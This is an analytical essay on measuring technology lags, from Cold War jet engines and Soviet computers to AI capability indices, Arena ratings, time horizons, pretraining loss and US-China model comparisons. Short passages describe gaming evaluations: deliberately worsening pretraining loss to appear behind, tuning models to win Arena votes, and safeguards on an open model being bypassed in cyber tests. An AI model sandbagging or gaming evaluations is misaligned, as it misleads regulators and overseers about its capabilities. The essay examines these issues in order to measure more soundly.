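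A single engine is weak evidence, though. The equation explained about 90 percent of the variation in dates, but its standard error was 9.6 quarters, or 2.4 years, so about a third of engines could be expected to miss their predicted dates by more than that. A delay of five years is about twice the standard error, but a delay of two years could easily be chance. Alexander and Nelson warned against using the equation for fine distinctions. Some of the error averages out across a group of engines, and they found that the two main American manufacturers, General Electric and Pratt & Whitney, were about two years ahead of the others.

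To compare countries, they also fitted an equation to 28 Soviet engines, because an index built from American engines might give extra weight to what American designers happened to emphasize. Economists call it the index number problem when two reasonable sets of weights rank the same products differently. The two equations differed mainly in the weight on temperature. A 10 percent rise in temperature corresponded to 3.7 years of American progress but 6.5 years of Soviet progress. American designers had concentrated on hotter turbines and the metals they require. Soviet designers seem to have worked more on the front of the engine, and they put an advanced type of compressor into production before the Americans did.

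Alexander and Nelson then used the American equation to date the Soviet engines, which gives a backward lag, and the Soviet equation to date the American engines, which gives a forward lag. Both measures showed an early Soviet lead that disappeared in the early 1950s, followed by a growing American lead. That agreement makes the direction of the change more credible than either calculation would alone. The size of the lead is less certain, because the Soviet equation had a standard error of 3.7 years.

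The method accounts only for the characteristics in the equation, and this equation leaves out price and how long an engine lasts in service. A country could therefore seem to catch up by building engines that perform well but wear out quickly. Alexander later became more doubtful about the approach. In *Measuring Technological Change of Heterogeneous Products*, Alexander and Mitchell (1984) fitted similar equations to milling machines, airliners and turbine engines. They concluded that product characteristics could not be relied on to measure technological change adequately, because of omitted variables.

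A regression also describes the average product of its time, but a lead usually means being ahead of the best. Later researchers addressed this with frontier methods, the best known of which is data envelopment analysis. It compares each product with the best existing products, or with mixtures of them, and the analyst doesn't have to choose one set of weights for all products.

For example, suppose the two best engines of a given thrust weigh 2,000 pounds with a fuel use of 1.0 and 3,000 pounds with a fuel use of 0.8. A mixture halfway between them would weigh 2,500 pounds and have a fuel use of 0.9. A rival's engine weighs 3,000 pounds and has a fuel use of 1.08. It would have to cut both by a sixth to match the mixture, so its efficiency score is 83 percent. To turn the score into a lag, the analyst repeats the calculation with the best engines of earlier years until the rival's engine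 matches them.

This method handles different design choices well, but it depends heavily on a few products. One exceptional engine or one data error can move the whole frontier. An unusual product may also get a perfect score only because nothing else resembles it.

### A lag in supercomputers

These methods are unnecessary when a single measure of performance is widely accepted. For supercomputers, that measure is how quickly they solve a standard problem, which a public list uses to rank the 500 fastest. In November 2013 Sergei Abramov, head of an institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences, estimated that Russia was five and a half years behind the United States in supercomputing. *Supercomputing Gap Seen as Threat to Economy* (Moukine, 2013) reported the figure without a calculation.

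Comparing the two countries' fastest machines gives a lag close to Abramov's figure. Russia's fastest supercomputer in 2013, Lomonosov, had a measured speed of about 900 trillion operations a second. The first American machine to exceed that was Roadrunner, which reached just over 1,000 trillion on the June 2008 list, 5.4 years before Abramov's statement. Abramov may have used another method, but the figure is at least consistent with a simple backward lag.

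The lag is shorter, at four years, if speed is defined as a machine's theoretical maximum. Moukine gives Lomonosov's maximum as 1,700 trillion operations a second. Roadrunner's was lower, and the first American machine on the list with a higher maximum than Lomonosov's was Jaguar, in November 2009.

Neither figure measures Russia's ability to make the parts. A Russian developer told Moukine that the country could make every component except the central processors, for which it relied on the American companies AMD and Intel. A country's lag in supercomputers can therefore be much shorter than its lag in making the chips inside them, as long as it can still buy those chips.

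### Expert panels

Governments have often asked experts to judge technologies that have no obvious measure of performance or are too secret for outsiders to measure. During the 1980s the Pentagon regularly gave Congress a comparison of 20 basic technologies, including computers, radar and propulsion. For each, it rated the United States superior, the Soviet Union superior or the two equal, with arrows where the balance was shifting. The Soviet Union did better in a separate table of weapons already in service.

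Rankings of this kind are easy to read, but they can't be converted into time. "United States superior" would apply equally to the three-year lead in computer memory and the ten-year lead in disks that the CIA estimated. The Pentagon also had a reason to draw attention to areas where the American lead was shrinking, because it was asking Congress for research money.

Other panels did estimate the gap in years. In November 1986 a group of business executives, officials and academics met in Virginia to discuss Soviet information technology. The CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* (1987) summarizes their conclusions alongside published research. Western experts generally put the Soviet Union five to ten years behind, or more, and thought it was even further behind in using the technology than in making it. This last judgment shows the advantage of a panel over a comparison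 of delivery dates, because experts could also consider poor maintenance, a lack of trained users and managers who had no reason to automate.

The disadvantage is that nobody else can repeat the calculation. A range of five to ten years is also so wide that the lag could have changed by several years without moving outside it. The range agrees fairly well with the CIA's 1985 report, but the two are not independent. CIA staff wrote both, and Goodman, whose history of Soviet computing had appeared in 1979, was on the panel. *A Chip in the Curtain* (Wellman, 1989) cites higher estimates from 1985, which put the gap in computer technology at 10 to 15 years.

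Experts often measure gaps in generations, which adds another source of confusion because generations vary in length. The conference report put Soviet microelectronics at least two generations behind, or about five years, which makes a generation about two and a half years long. For complete computers, Gilbert gives five to eight years for a Western generation and about a decade for a Soviet one. A two-generation gap could therefore mean about five years for chips or as many as 16 for computers. A follower moving at the Soviet pace could need about 20 years to advance two computer generations.

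### What each method assumes about rates of progress

All these methods measure the past, so using them to describe the future requires an assumption about how fast each side will improve. Comparing first achievements gives only one lag for each event, and an analyst may be tempted to apply it to the next. In November 1952, an analyst who expected the Soviet Union to take 49 months again, as it had with the atomic bomb, would have predicted a Soviet hydrogen bomb in December 1956. The first Soviet test came more than three years earlier than that, and even the two-stage design came a year earlier.

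Matching products gives a series of lags, which can show whether the follower is keeping up. The CIA's nine pairs of microprocessors suggest that the Soviet Union was falling further behind. The four copies that appeared from 1977 to 1979 were four years behind on average, and the five from 1981 to 1983 were six years behind. The lag grew by about two years over four years, so if both sides were improving steadily, Soviet designers were progressing at about half the American rate. But nine chips are a small sample, and Soviet engineers may sometimes have chosen to copy an older design because it was easier to make. In minicomputers, however, the lag the CIA measured fell from four or five years for the SM-4 to three years for its successor, though the CIA was unsure which American machine the successor had copied.

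The CIA nevertheless forecast that the American lead would increase by one to three years in all the main computer technologies by 1986. The report used information up to November 1984, and only a forward lag could grow by three years in the little more than two years that remained. The report does not distinguish between forward and backward lags, so a reader could easily have taken the forecast for a prediction about the lags in the table.

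Because Alexander and Nelson's index is a date, it shows American technology advancing by an average of one year per year, however much or little engines actually improve. They found weak signs of faster progress in the most recent third of their data. But these would have disappeared if they had predicted the date raised to the power of 1.8 instead of the date itself, and they had no independent reason to prefer either form. An index measured in years can show who is ahead, but it is poorly suited to showing whether the whole field is speeding up.

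Experts at a 1986 conference predicted that the Soviet Union would still be five to ten years behind in 1995, with about the same technology that the United States had in 1986. The forecast assumed little change in Soviet political institutions, but the country broke up in 1991. To stay nine years behind, the Soviet Union would only have had to match the pace of Western progress nine years earlier. The experts thought that Western progress was probably accelerating in some areas. If so, the difference in what the two sides' computers could do would have widened every year while the lag in years stayed the same.

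## Scales for comparing AI models

Unlike the Cold War analysts, people comparing AI models have many common tests, but most are informative for only a few years. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of school and university subjects, is typical. When it came out in 2020, the best model, GPT-3, scored 43.9 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. Scores could hardly rise further because about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, as the newsletter Understanding AI points out.

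GPT-4.1 scores less than four points higher than GPT-4 on MMLU but 11 points higher on the ECI, where 11 points is more than half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A test that is too hard also hides differences, because a weak model and a very weak one both score zero.

### How the ECI joins tests together

A scale that covers many years has to connect models that never took the same test. Suppose one model took an easy test and a medium one, and a later model took the medium test and a hard one. The medium test links the two models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, turned this idea into the method behind the ECI. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

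score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. The slope is steep when the questions are about equally hard, because a model that can answer one can answer most of the others. It is shallow when the benchmark mixes easy and hard questions.

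Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and kept only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. A program adjusted every C, D and α until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones, with a small penalty on extreme values. The researchers did not use release dates or compute in the fit, so they found the steady rise in capability over time without assuming it.

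Someone has to choose the scale's zero and unit, because many sets of numbers fit the same scores equally well. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves each C − D, and therefore every prediction, unchanged. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Epoch AI's public index instead sets these two models at 130 and 150, so the difference of 0.84 became 20 points, and one original unit equals about 24 points.

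Predicted scores are easy to calculate for WinoGrande because its D is 0 and its α is 1. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, so its predicted score is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.60)), or 83 percent. The same calculation gives 93 percent for GPT-5.

### What a distance on the ECI means

The 20 points between the anchors correspond to different percentage-point gains on different benchmarks. On WinoGrande, they raise the predicted score from 86 to 93 percent. On a hypothetical harder benchmark with a difficulty of 2.23 and a slope of 3, they would raise it from 22 to 78 percent.

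On WinoGrande, for example, each ECI point raises the odds of a correct answer by about 4 percent, whether the model starts at 100 or at 150. Equal gaps in ECI are equal only in their effect on the odds, and only because Ho and colleagues chose this S-shaped curve for its simplicity. Another S-shaped curve could give the same ranking with different gaps between models.

A single number, the ECI score, describes most models fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81 percent of the variation on average. The exceptions show where developers specialize. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Two models with the same ECI score can therefore perform quite differently on a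 particular task.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count about twice as much, even if no model answered any new questions. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of the models that academic papers test, the index also credits each model with its best result on a benchmark, whatever the setting. A high score may therefore depend on a slow and expensive setting that few customers use.

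Adding new results to the index also changes old scores, except for the anchors, which stay fixed. In Epoch AI's data on models up to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0. By September 2026, their scores were 153.1 and 153.3, which reversed their order. Scores compared over time should therefore all come from the same edition of the index.

Changes in the rate of progress are harder to establish than the scores themselves. Ho and colleagues simulated data in which the rate of progress suddenly doubled, and with a realistic amount of noise their method detected the change within two to three months. But when they simulated steady progress, the method falsely detected an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average, so an apparent speed-up on the ECI needs support from another measure.

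### Weighted averages

Artificial Analysis computes its index more simply, as a weighted average of a model's scores on a set of benchmarks. Anyone with the scores and weights can check the arithmetic, which is an advantage over a statistical fit.

An index that averages benchmark scores treats all percentage points alike. Going from 50 to 55 percent on a benchmark adds as much to the index as going from 90 to 95 percent, but the first gain raises the odds of a correct answer by 22 percent, while the second more than doubles them. As leading models approach the top of a benchmark, their scores bunch together, and a follower seems to catch up even if the leader is still improving as fast as before.

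To prevent this, the publisher has to replace old benchmarks with harder ones. Every model's score then changes, so a 51 in the new edition is not the same as a 51 in the old one. The ECI can add a hard benchmark without this jump because its formula accounts for the benchmark's difficulty.

### Head-to-head votes and the 2.7 percent lead

Arena has no fixed questions. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena converts the votes into ratings like those of chess players. With the usual chess formula, a model that is d points ahead should win this share of votes, counting ties as half:

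share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

This is the same curve as in the ECI, with a rival model in place of the benchmark.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a widely cited annual survey, uses Arena ratings to conclude that the performance gap between the United States and China "has effectively closed". In March 2026 the top American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a rating of 1,503, and the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The report calls the 39-point difference a 2.7 percent lead, which is 39 divided by 1,464.

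A percentage lead in Arena ratings has no meaning, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Arena could subtract 1,000 from every rating without changing any predicted vote. Ratings of 1,503 and 1,464 would become 503 and 464, and the same lead would go from 2.7 percent to 8.4 percent. Similarly, 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. Stanford HAI puts the 49-point lead of closed over open-weight models at 3.4 percent in one place and 3.3 percent in another, apparently because it divided by a different model's rating.

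The formula converts the 39-point lead into a win rate of 55.6 percent, so voters should prefer the American model in about that share of comparisons. A user who tried both models a few times would probably not notice the difference. The 174-point gap between the best closed and open-weight models in May 2023 corresponds to a win rate of 73 percent.

Two models can split the vote almost evenly without being equally capable, though, because many everyday requests are easy enough for both to answer well, and voters then choose by taste. In mid-March 2026, the best American model in Epoch AI's data scored 158.6 on the ECI and the best Chinese model scored 148.2, a gap half as large as the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. (The data do not include Dola-Seed.) Even on Arena, the top American rating had taken 13 months to rise 98 points, so 39 points were about five months of progress. Stanford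 HAI's conclusion is reasonable for the answers that Arena's visitors prefer, but too broad for performance in general.

Arena ratings can also be gamed. Stanford HAI cites an analysis by Singh and colleagues, who argue that developers can test several variants of a model before one appears publicly. They also found that training on data from Arena-style votes improves results on tests derived from Arena. A high rating may therefore partly reflect skill at winning votes.

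### Time horizons

For readers who don't already know the scales, METR's time horizon is easier to interpret than an ECI score or an Arena rating because its unit is human working time. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, cites a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. This figure describes the difficulty of the task, which the model may finish much faster than a person would.

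METR records how long people take on each task and which tasks the model completes. It then fits an S-shaped curve of success against the logarithm of human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. METR therefore bases a task's difficulty on how long people take, whereas the ECI bases it on the scores of other models.

Time horizons grow exponentially, so a lead is easiest to measure in doublings. METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* reports a later estimate of about 3.5 months for recent models, or roughly tenfold growth a year. A model with a quarter of the leader's horizon is two doublings behind, which is about seven months at the faster rate and fourteen at the slower one.

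Ho and colleagues compared the two scales and found that capability predicted the horizon well:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The formula gives a horizon of about 8 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3 hours for GPT-5. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 4.5 points on the public index. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 3.8 months, which is close to METR's estimate. This agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated measures, because both scales emphasize software tasks.

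METR also needs tasks that the best models often fail. If a model completes nearly everything in the set, the curve has no clear crossing point, so the scale is least reliable for the best models, which matter most in judging a lead. Adding longer tasks is expensive because someone has to spend days doing them first. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

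### Pretraining loss

These scales all measure finished models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes that developers also compare their models' pretraining loss, arguing that later training draws on abilities that come from better prediction. Loss has no ceiling like the one that made MMLU uninformative, and developers can measure it before a model has learned to do any particular job.

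*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. The developer shows the model the start of a text and looks up the probability the model gave to the actual next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, which is 0.92 for a probability of 40 percent and 0.69 for 50 percent. The pretraining loss is the average over all the tokens, and lower is better.

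OpenAI published this figure for 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 0.761. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 percent for the correct next token.

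Most of the later improvement was recent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period must therefore have come after pretraining.

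The flat part of the curve may be partly an artifact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the figures may not correct for this. Suppose a model's average loss is 0.90 on a file of 1,000 tokens, for a total of 900. If a new tokenizer cuts the file into 900 longer tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well has an average loss of 1.00. A better model could therefore show no improvement in average loss. The philosopher Toby Ord worried more generally that the curve's shape was an artifact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that the sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the acceleration.

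### When loss and capability disagree

In a reply dated December 4, 2026, Kaplan accepts that loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan then compares OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's private version of the ECI to show how much loss leaves out. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, reproduces the figures, and the last column here adds Epoch AI's public scores.

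| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either but scores well below o3, so a limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Among Anthropic's own models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their index scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

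Anthropic has an interest in how any shared limit works, and outsiders cannot rerun its private tests. But the public ECI ranks all these models in the same order as those tests, so the argument does not depend on Anthropic's benchmarks.

Converting the gaps into time makes the disagreement clearer. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 and o3 within seven weeks of each other in early 2025. At the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, o3's loss was 14 months behind GPT-4.5's. On the public ECI, o3 was 9.4 points ahead, or eight months at 14 points a year. The two figures measure progress in different stages of training.

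In 2026 the imbalance reversed. According to 机器之心, METR found no acceleration in the ECI comparable to the acceleration in loss. Different parts of software can therefore advance at different rates, just as models and chips can. For several years OpenAI gained mainly from reinforcement learning, and then pretraining progress sped up. A follower that copied only the reinforcement learning could match the leader's current products and still have a weaker base for its next ones.

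Loss is also easy to manipulate. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Kaplan's warning that a developer could adjust its training so that loss looks worse without making the finished model weaker. This would do the developer almost no harm, because customers don't pay for low loss. A developer that wanted to appear behind would do itself more harm by lowering its score on a capability index, since it would have to sell a worse product or misreport the results.

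### Rankings, months and percentages

To measure a backward lag, an analyst finds when the leader first matched the follower's score. This requires only a reliable ranking of models and their release dates. If Epoch AI stretched the ECI so that every point above 150 counted double, score gaps above 150 would double, but the date on which the leader first matched a given model would stay the same.

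Trend lines, forward lags and claims of acceleration also depend on the spacing between scores. The stretched ECI, for example, would show a sudden speed-up at 150 that no developer had caused. A percentage lead also requires a true zero. Of these scales, only the time horizon has a zero that makes ratios useful, so it makes sense to call a ten-hour horizon twice a five-hour one. Loss has a zero too, but no model can reach it on ordinary text, because some of what people write is unpredictable.

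| Scale | Can it support a lead in months? |
|---|---|
| ECI | Yes, if all scores come from one edition |
| Time horizon | Yes, for software tasks of a length METR can test |
| Weighted average | Only if the same edition includes the leader's older models |
| Arena | Roughly; a single leaderboard gives only a ranking of preferences |
| Pretraining loss | Only for pretraining, and only on the same text with comparable tokens |

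Scores with similar names may belong to different scales. Anthropic built its index using Epoch AI's method but added many private benchmarks, and according to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*, the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Claude Fable 5 scores 169.9 on Anthropic's version and 162.5 on the public one. Subtracting a rival's public score from Fable 5's score on Anthropic's version would add more than seven points to the lead, or about half a year of progress at the recent pace.

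Comparing loss between companies is even riskier. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 and the 0.237 that Anthropic reports for Claude Fable 5.2 do not show which company is better at pretraining, because the companies measured them separately and on different data. To make the losses comparable, the companies would have to test their models on the same unseen text and divide the total loss by the number of characters, which does not depend on the tokenizer.

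## Why estimates of the same model lag disagree

In the spring and summer of 2026, five comparisons put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro two to eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results made it about equal to models that Anthropic and OpenAI had released two months earlier. yaroslavvb found a lag of 2.2 months on the Artificial Analysis index. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported five months on short hacking tasks and at least seven on simulated computer networks. AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, found about eight months across five fields. All five comparisons used the same model, so the differences come from how people measured it.

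Estimates for whole groups of models disagree just as much, and a government could cite a competent source for almost any figure from about three to twelve months. In late May, Edwards and Emberson (2026) estimated that open models were four months behind state-of-the-art closed models, while Ihle (2026) put them eight to ten months behind on private benchmarks. Until July, according to Axios, American policymakers took comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Raschka's comparison of December 3 puts the best open-weight model, which is Chinese, 93 days behind.

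### Deciding when a follower has caught up

Edwards and Emberson made their estimate for Epoch AI, using the ECI. They repeated the same calculation for every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026:

1. Find the open-weight model with the highest score so far.
2. Draw a random sample of the benchmark results behind the index, allowing repeats, and recalculate every model's score from it. Do this many times. (Statisticians call this a bootstrap. It shows how far the scores depend on which results happen to be available.)
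3. In each recalculation, compare the open-weight model with every closed model that once held the record.
4. Treat a former record holder as matched if the open-weight model beats it in at least 5 percent of the recalculations.
5. Find the last day on which a matched model still held the record, and count the days since then.

The lag averaged four months over all the days. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to score strictly higher than the closed one, the average rose to six months, even though the models and benchmark results were the same.

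For example, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on April 20 with a score of 151.6. The first closed model to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on November 18 with a score of 153.5. Under the strict rule, K2.6 was therefore five months behind on its release day. But suppose K2.6 beat Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December, in 6 percent of the recalculations, and almost never beat the models released on February 5. The 5 percent rule would then count from February 5 and give a lag of less than two and a half months.

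Under the 5 percent rule, noisier benchmark data shorten the measured lag, because a weaker model wins a recalculation by luck more often. If Epoch AI collected more results and narrowed its margins of error, the measured lag would probably grow even though no model had changed. Four months is therefore closer to the shortest lag consistent with the data than to a best guess.

The score gap supports the longer figure. It averaged 8 points, with a 90 percent interval of 7 to 11. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, 8 points equal about seven months.

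CAISI's figure may also depend on whether a model is matched to the leader's next weaker model or its next stronger one. CAISI described DeepSeek V4 as similar to GPT-5, which was more than eight months old. On the ECI, no model clearly beat GPT-5 until Gemini 3 Pro, and counting from that release would give a lag of just over five months. This can't be the whole explanation, because the trend lines CAISI fitted to American and Chinese models were also about eight months apart.

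### Tolerance, period and membership

Epoch AI used a simpler rule to compare the United States and China. For each day, it took the best Chinese score and measured how long it had been since the best American score was no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag averaged 7 months from 2023 to the end of 2025 and ranged from 4 to 14 months.

One ECI point is less than a month of progress at the recent pace, but raising the tolerance by one point can change the lag by more than a month because record scores rise in jumps. In Epoch AI's data for the end of 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3, which was 1.5 points below OpenAI's o3. With a tolerance of one point, o3 was still ahead, so the lag on December 31 was counted from o3's release in April and came to eight and a half months. With a tolerance of two points, Qwen3-Max would have matched o3, and the lag would have been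 less than six months, counted from xAI's release of the slightly stronger Grok 4 in July.

Estimates also depend on the period they cover. The lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. That long wait raises the average for the whole period, so the seven-month average poorly describes the lag on any particular day.

Two Epoch AI averages covering almost the same years seem at first to conflict. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed by three months on average since January 2023, less than half its figure for Chinese models, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight.

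Much of the difference probably comes from which models each group includes. The open-weight group includes American models, above all Meta's Llama series, and Raschka puts Llama 3.1 405B only 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024. Ihle also found that counting only Chinese open models made the gap notably longer before that release but changed it little afterward. The rule may explain some of the rest, if the October estimate resolved uncertainty in favor of open models as the May estimate did.

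By December 2026 Chinese developers had taken the lead among open-weight models. Raschka found Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, 177 days behind. Using "open-weight" as a stand-in for "Chinese" therefore now gives roughly the right answer, which it did not in 2023.

Raschka's figures also depend on the end date. For a lag at release, Raschka counts to the day the weights became public, which is often later than the day customers could first use the model. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind by this rule, but Moonshot had launched it 11 days before publishing the weights, so counting to the launch gives 84 days. The lag also varies with the date of the comparison, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4.

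An estimate can also go out of date quickly because the frontier advances. The best closed model in Epoch AI's May data, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 159.4. In November, Bogaart and colleagues reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. Even allowing for small changes between editions of the index, the frontier rose by about 15 points in less than seven months, so a four-month lag measured in the spring may not have held in the winter.

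### Public and private benchmarks

Ihle, who runs the WeirdML benchmark, measured the lag on each of 17 benchmarks separately instead of combining scores into an index. For each benchmark, Ihle set a series of thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model crossing it. This produced about 110 gaps, each dated by the open model's release.

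In May 2026, open models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. The obvious explanation is that developers of open models have tuned them more heavily to the public tests or let some of the questions into the training data. Epoch AI warns that its estimate may understate the lag for this reason. Ihle suspects that the lag is longer still in everyday work, because developers also train on the kinds of tasks in private benchmarks, but calls this speculation.

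Several other things could make the private gap look too long:

- Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through other hosting companies. Mistakes in a host's setup can make a model perform worse, and this affects private benchmarks most.
- All three of the benchmarks that Ihle classes as reasoning are private. Open models may be weak at reasoning rather than at unfamiliar questions.
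- OpenAI had special access to FrontierMath, and closed models may have seen some of the ARC-AGI questions when testers sent them to the developers' servers. Either would let closed models cross thresholds early.

A winner's curse would also lengthen the measured gap between closed and open models. The first model to cross a threshold has often had a lucky run, and testers usually run more closed models than open ones, so closed models get more chances of a lucky run. This would affect public and private benchmarks alike, so it does little to explain why the gap differs between them.

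The data also required many judgments. Few benchmarks have tested every important model, so for each threshold Claude Opus 4.7 decided whether a missing model would probably have crossed it first. Ihle overruled some of these decisions, always to include a gap that Claude had rejected. Some scores from 2023 and 2024 came from the models' developers. The code and data are public, so other researchers can redo the analysis, and they could reasonably get different figures.

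These problems make the exact size of the private gap uncertain, but poor hosting is unlikely to be its main cause. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on rented Nvidia chips with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and checked that it could reproduce the company's result on GPQA-Diamond, a science test. It still found an eight-month lag.

### Which skills the tests cover

AISI found different lags for the same open-weight model on two kinds of hacking test. Its narrow tasks each test one skill, at levels from beginner to expert. On 70 of these tasks, with five attempts at each, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On simulated networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute's headline figure of four to seven months therefore covers the results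 of both kinds of test and is not a margin of error for either.

AISI regards the networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan. If models mostly stall because they lose track, the longer lag may reflect their ability to do sustained work in general as much as their hacking skill.

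Epoch AI measures hacking skills on a separate index, the Cyber ECI. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI and AISI used different tasks, so this result doesn't show that the gap had widened since AISI's tests.

Estimates also depend on whether analysts count average or best performance. In the joint UK AISI / CAISI tests, Kimi K3 got a little over halfway through the 32-step network attack on average, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The best closed models had done so in six or seven out of ten. Kimi K3 was therefore well behind on average progress, but had already caught up if the criterion is completing the attack at least once. The institutes did not give a lag in months, which seems wise, since Kimi K3's overall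 score rested on a single benchmark.

AISI gave each model the same number of tokens, not the same amount of money. At advertised prices, a full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with the Chinese model for the price of one with the American model. At equal cost, the lag would be shorter on tasks where repeated attempts help, but they don't help if the model can never get past a step.

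Anthropic compared dates of first achievement, as analysts once did for atomic bombs. In April, it announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits by itself. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 was also strong at this. The paper did not claim that the two models were equally good, so five months is how long this kind of ability took to spread, which may be shorter than the time needed to match Mythos Preview's performance.

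They also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, but never got past those of Claude models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but the finding matters for any estimate of the cyber gap. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the safeguards of American models before testing them, to measure the models' maximum capabilities. Most criminals can't do that, so for them the gap between the best closed model they can misuse and the best open one may be much smaller than the published lag, or may not exist.

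### CAISI's eight months

The disagreement over DeepSeek V4 is the sharpest, because CAISI and DeepSeek were describing the same model within days of each other. DeepSeek chose the benchmarks in its own report, so it could easily leave out bad results. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw any scores, but it isn't neutral either. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and its parent agency describes it as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI".

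CAISI estimated capability much as the ECI does, but from individual questions instead of whole benchmarks. On its scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, and GPT-5.5, released in the same week as DeepSeek V4, scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were therefore about 14 times DeepSeek V4's.

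The scores on the nine benchmarks explain how both sides could reach their conclusions.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% |
| PortBench (software, private) | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, semi-private) | 46% | 63% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 74% | 79% |
| FrontierScience | 74% | 72% |
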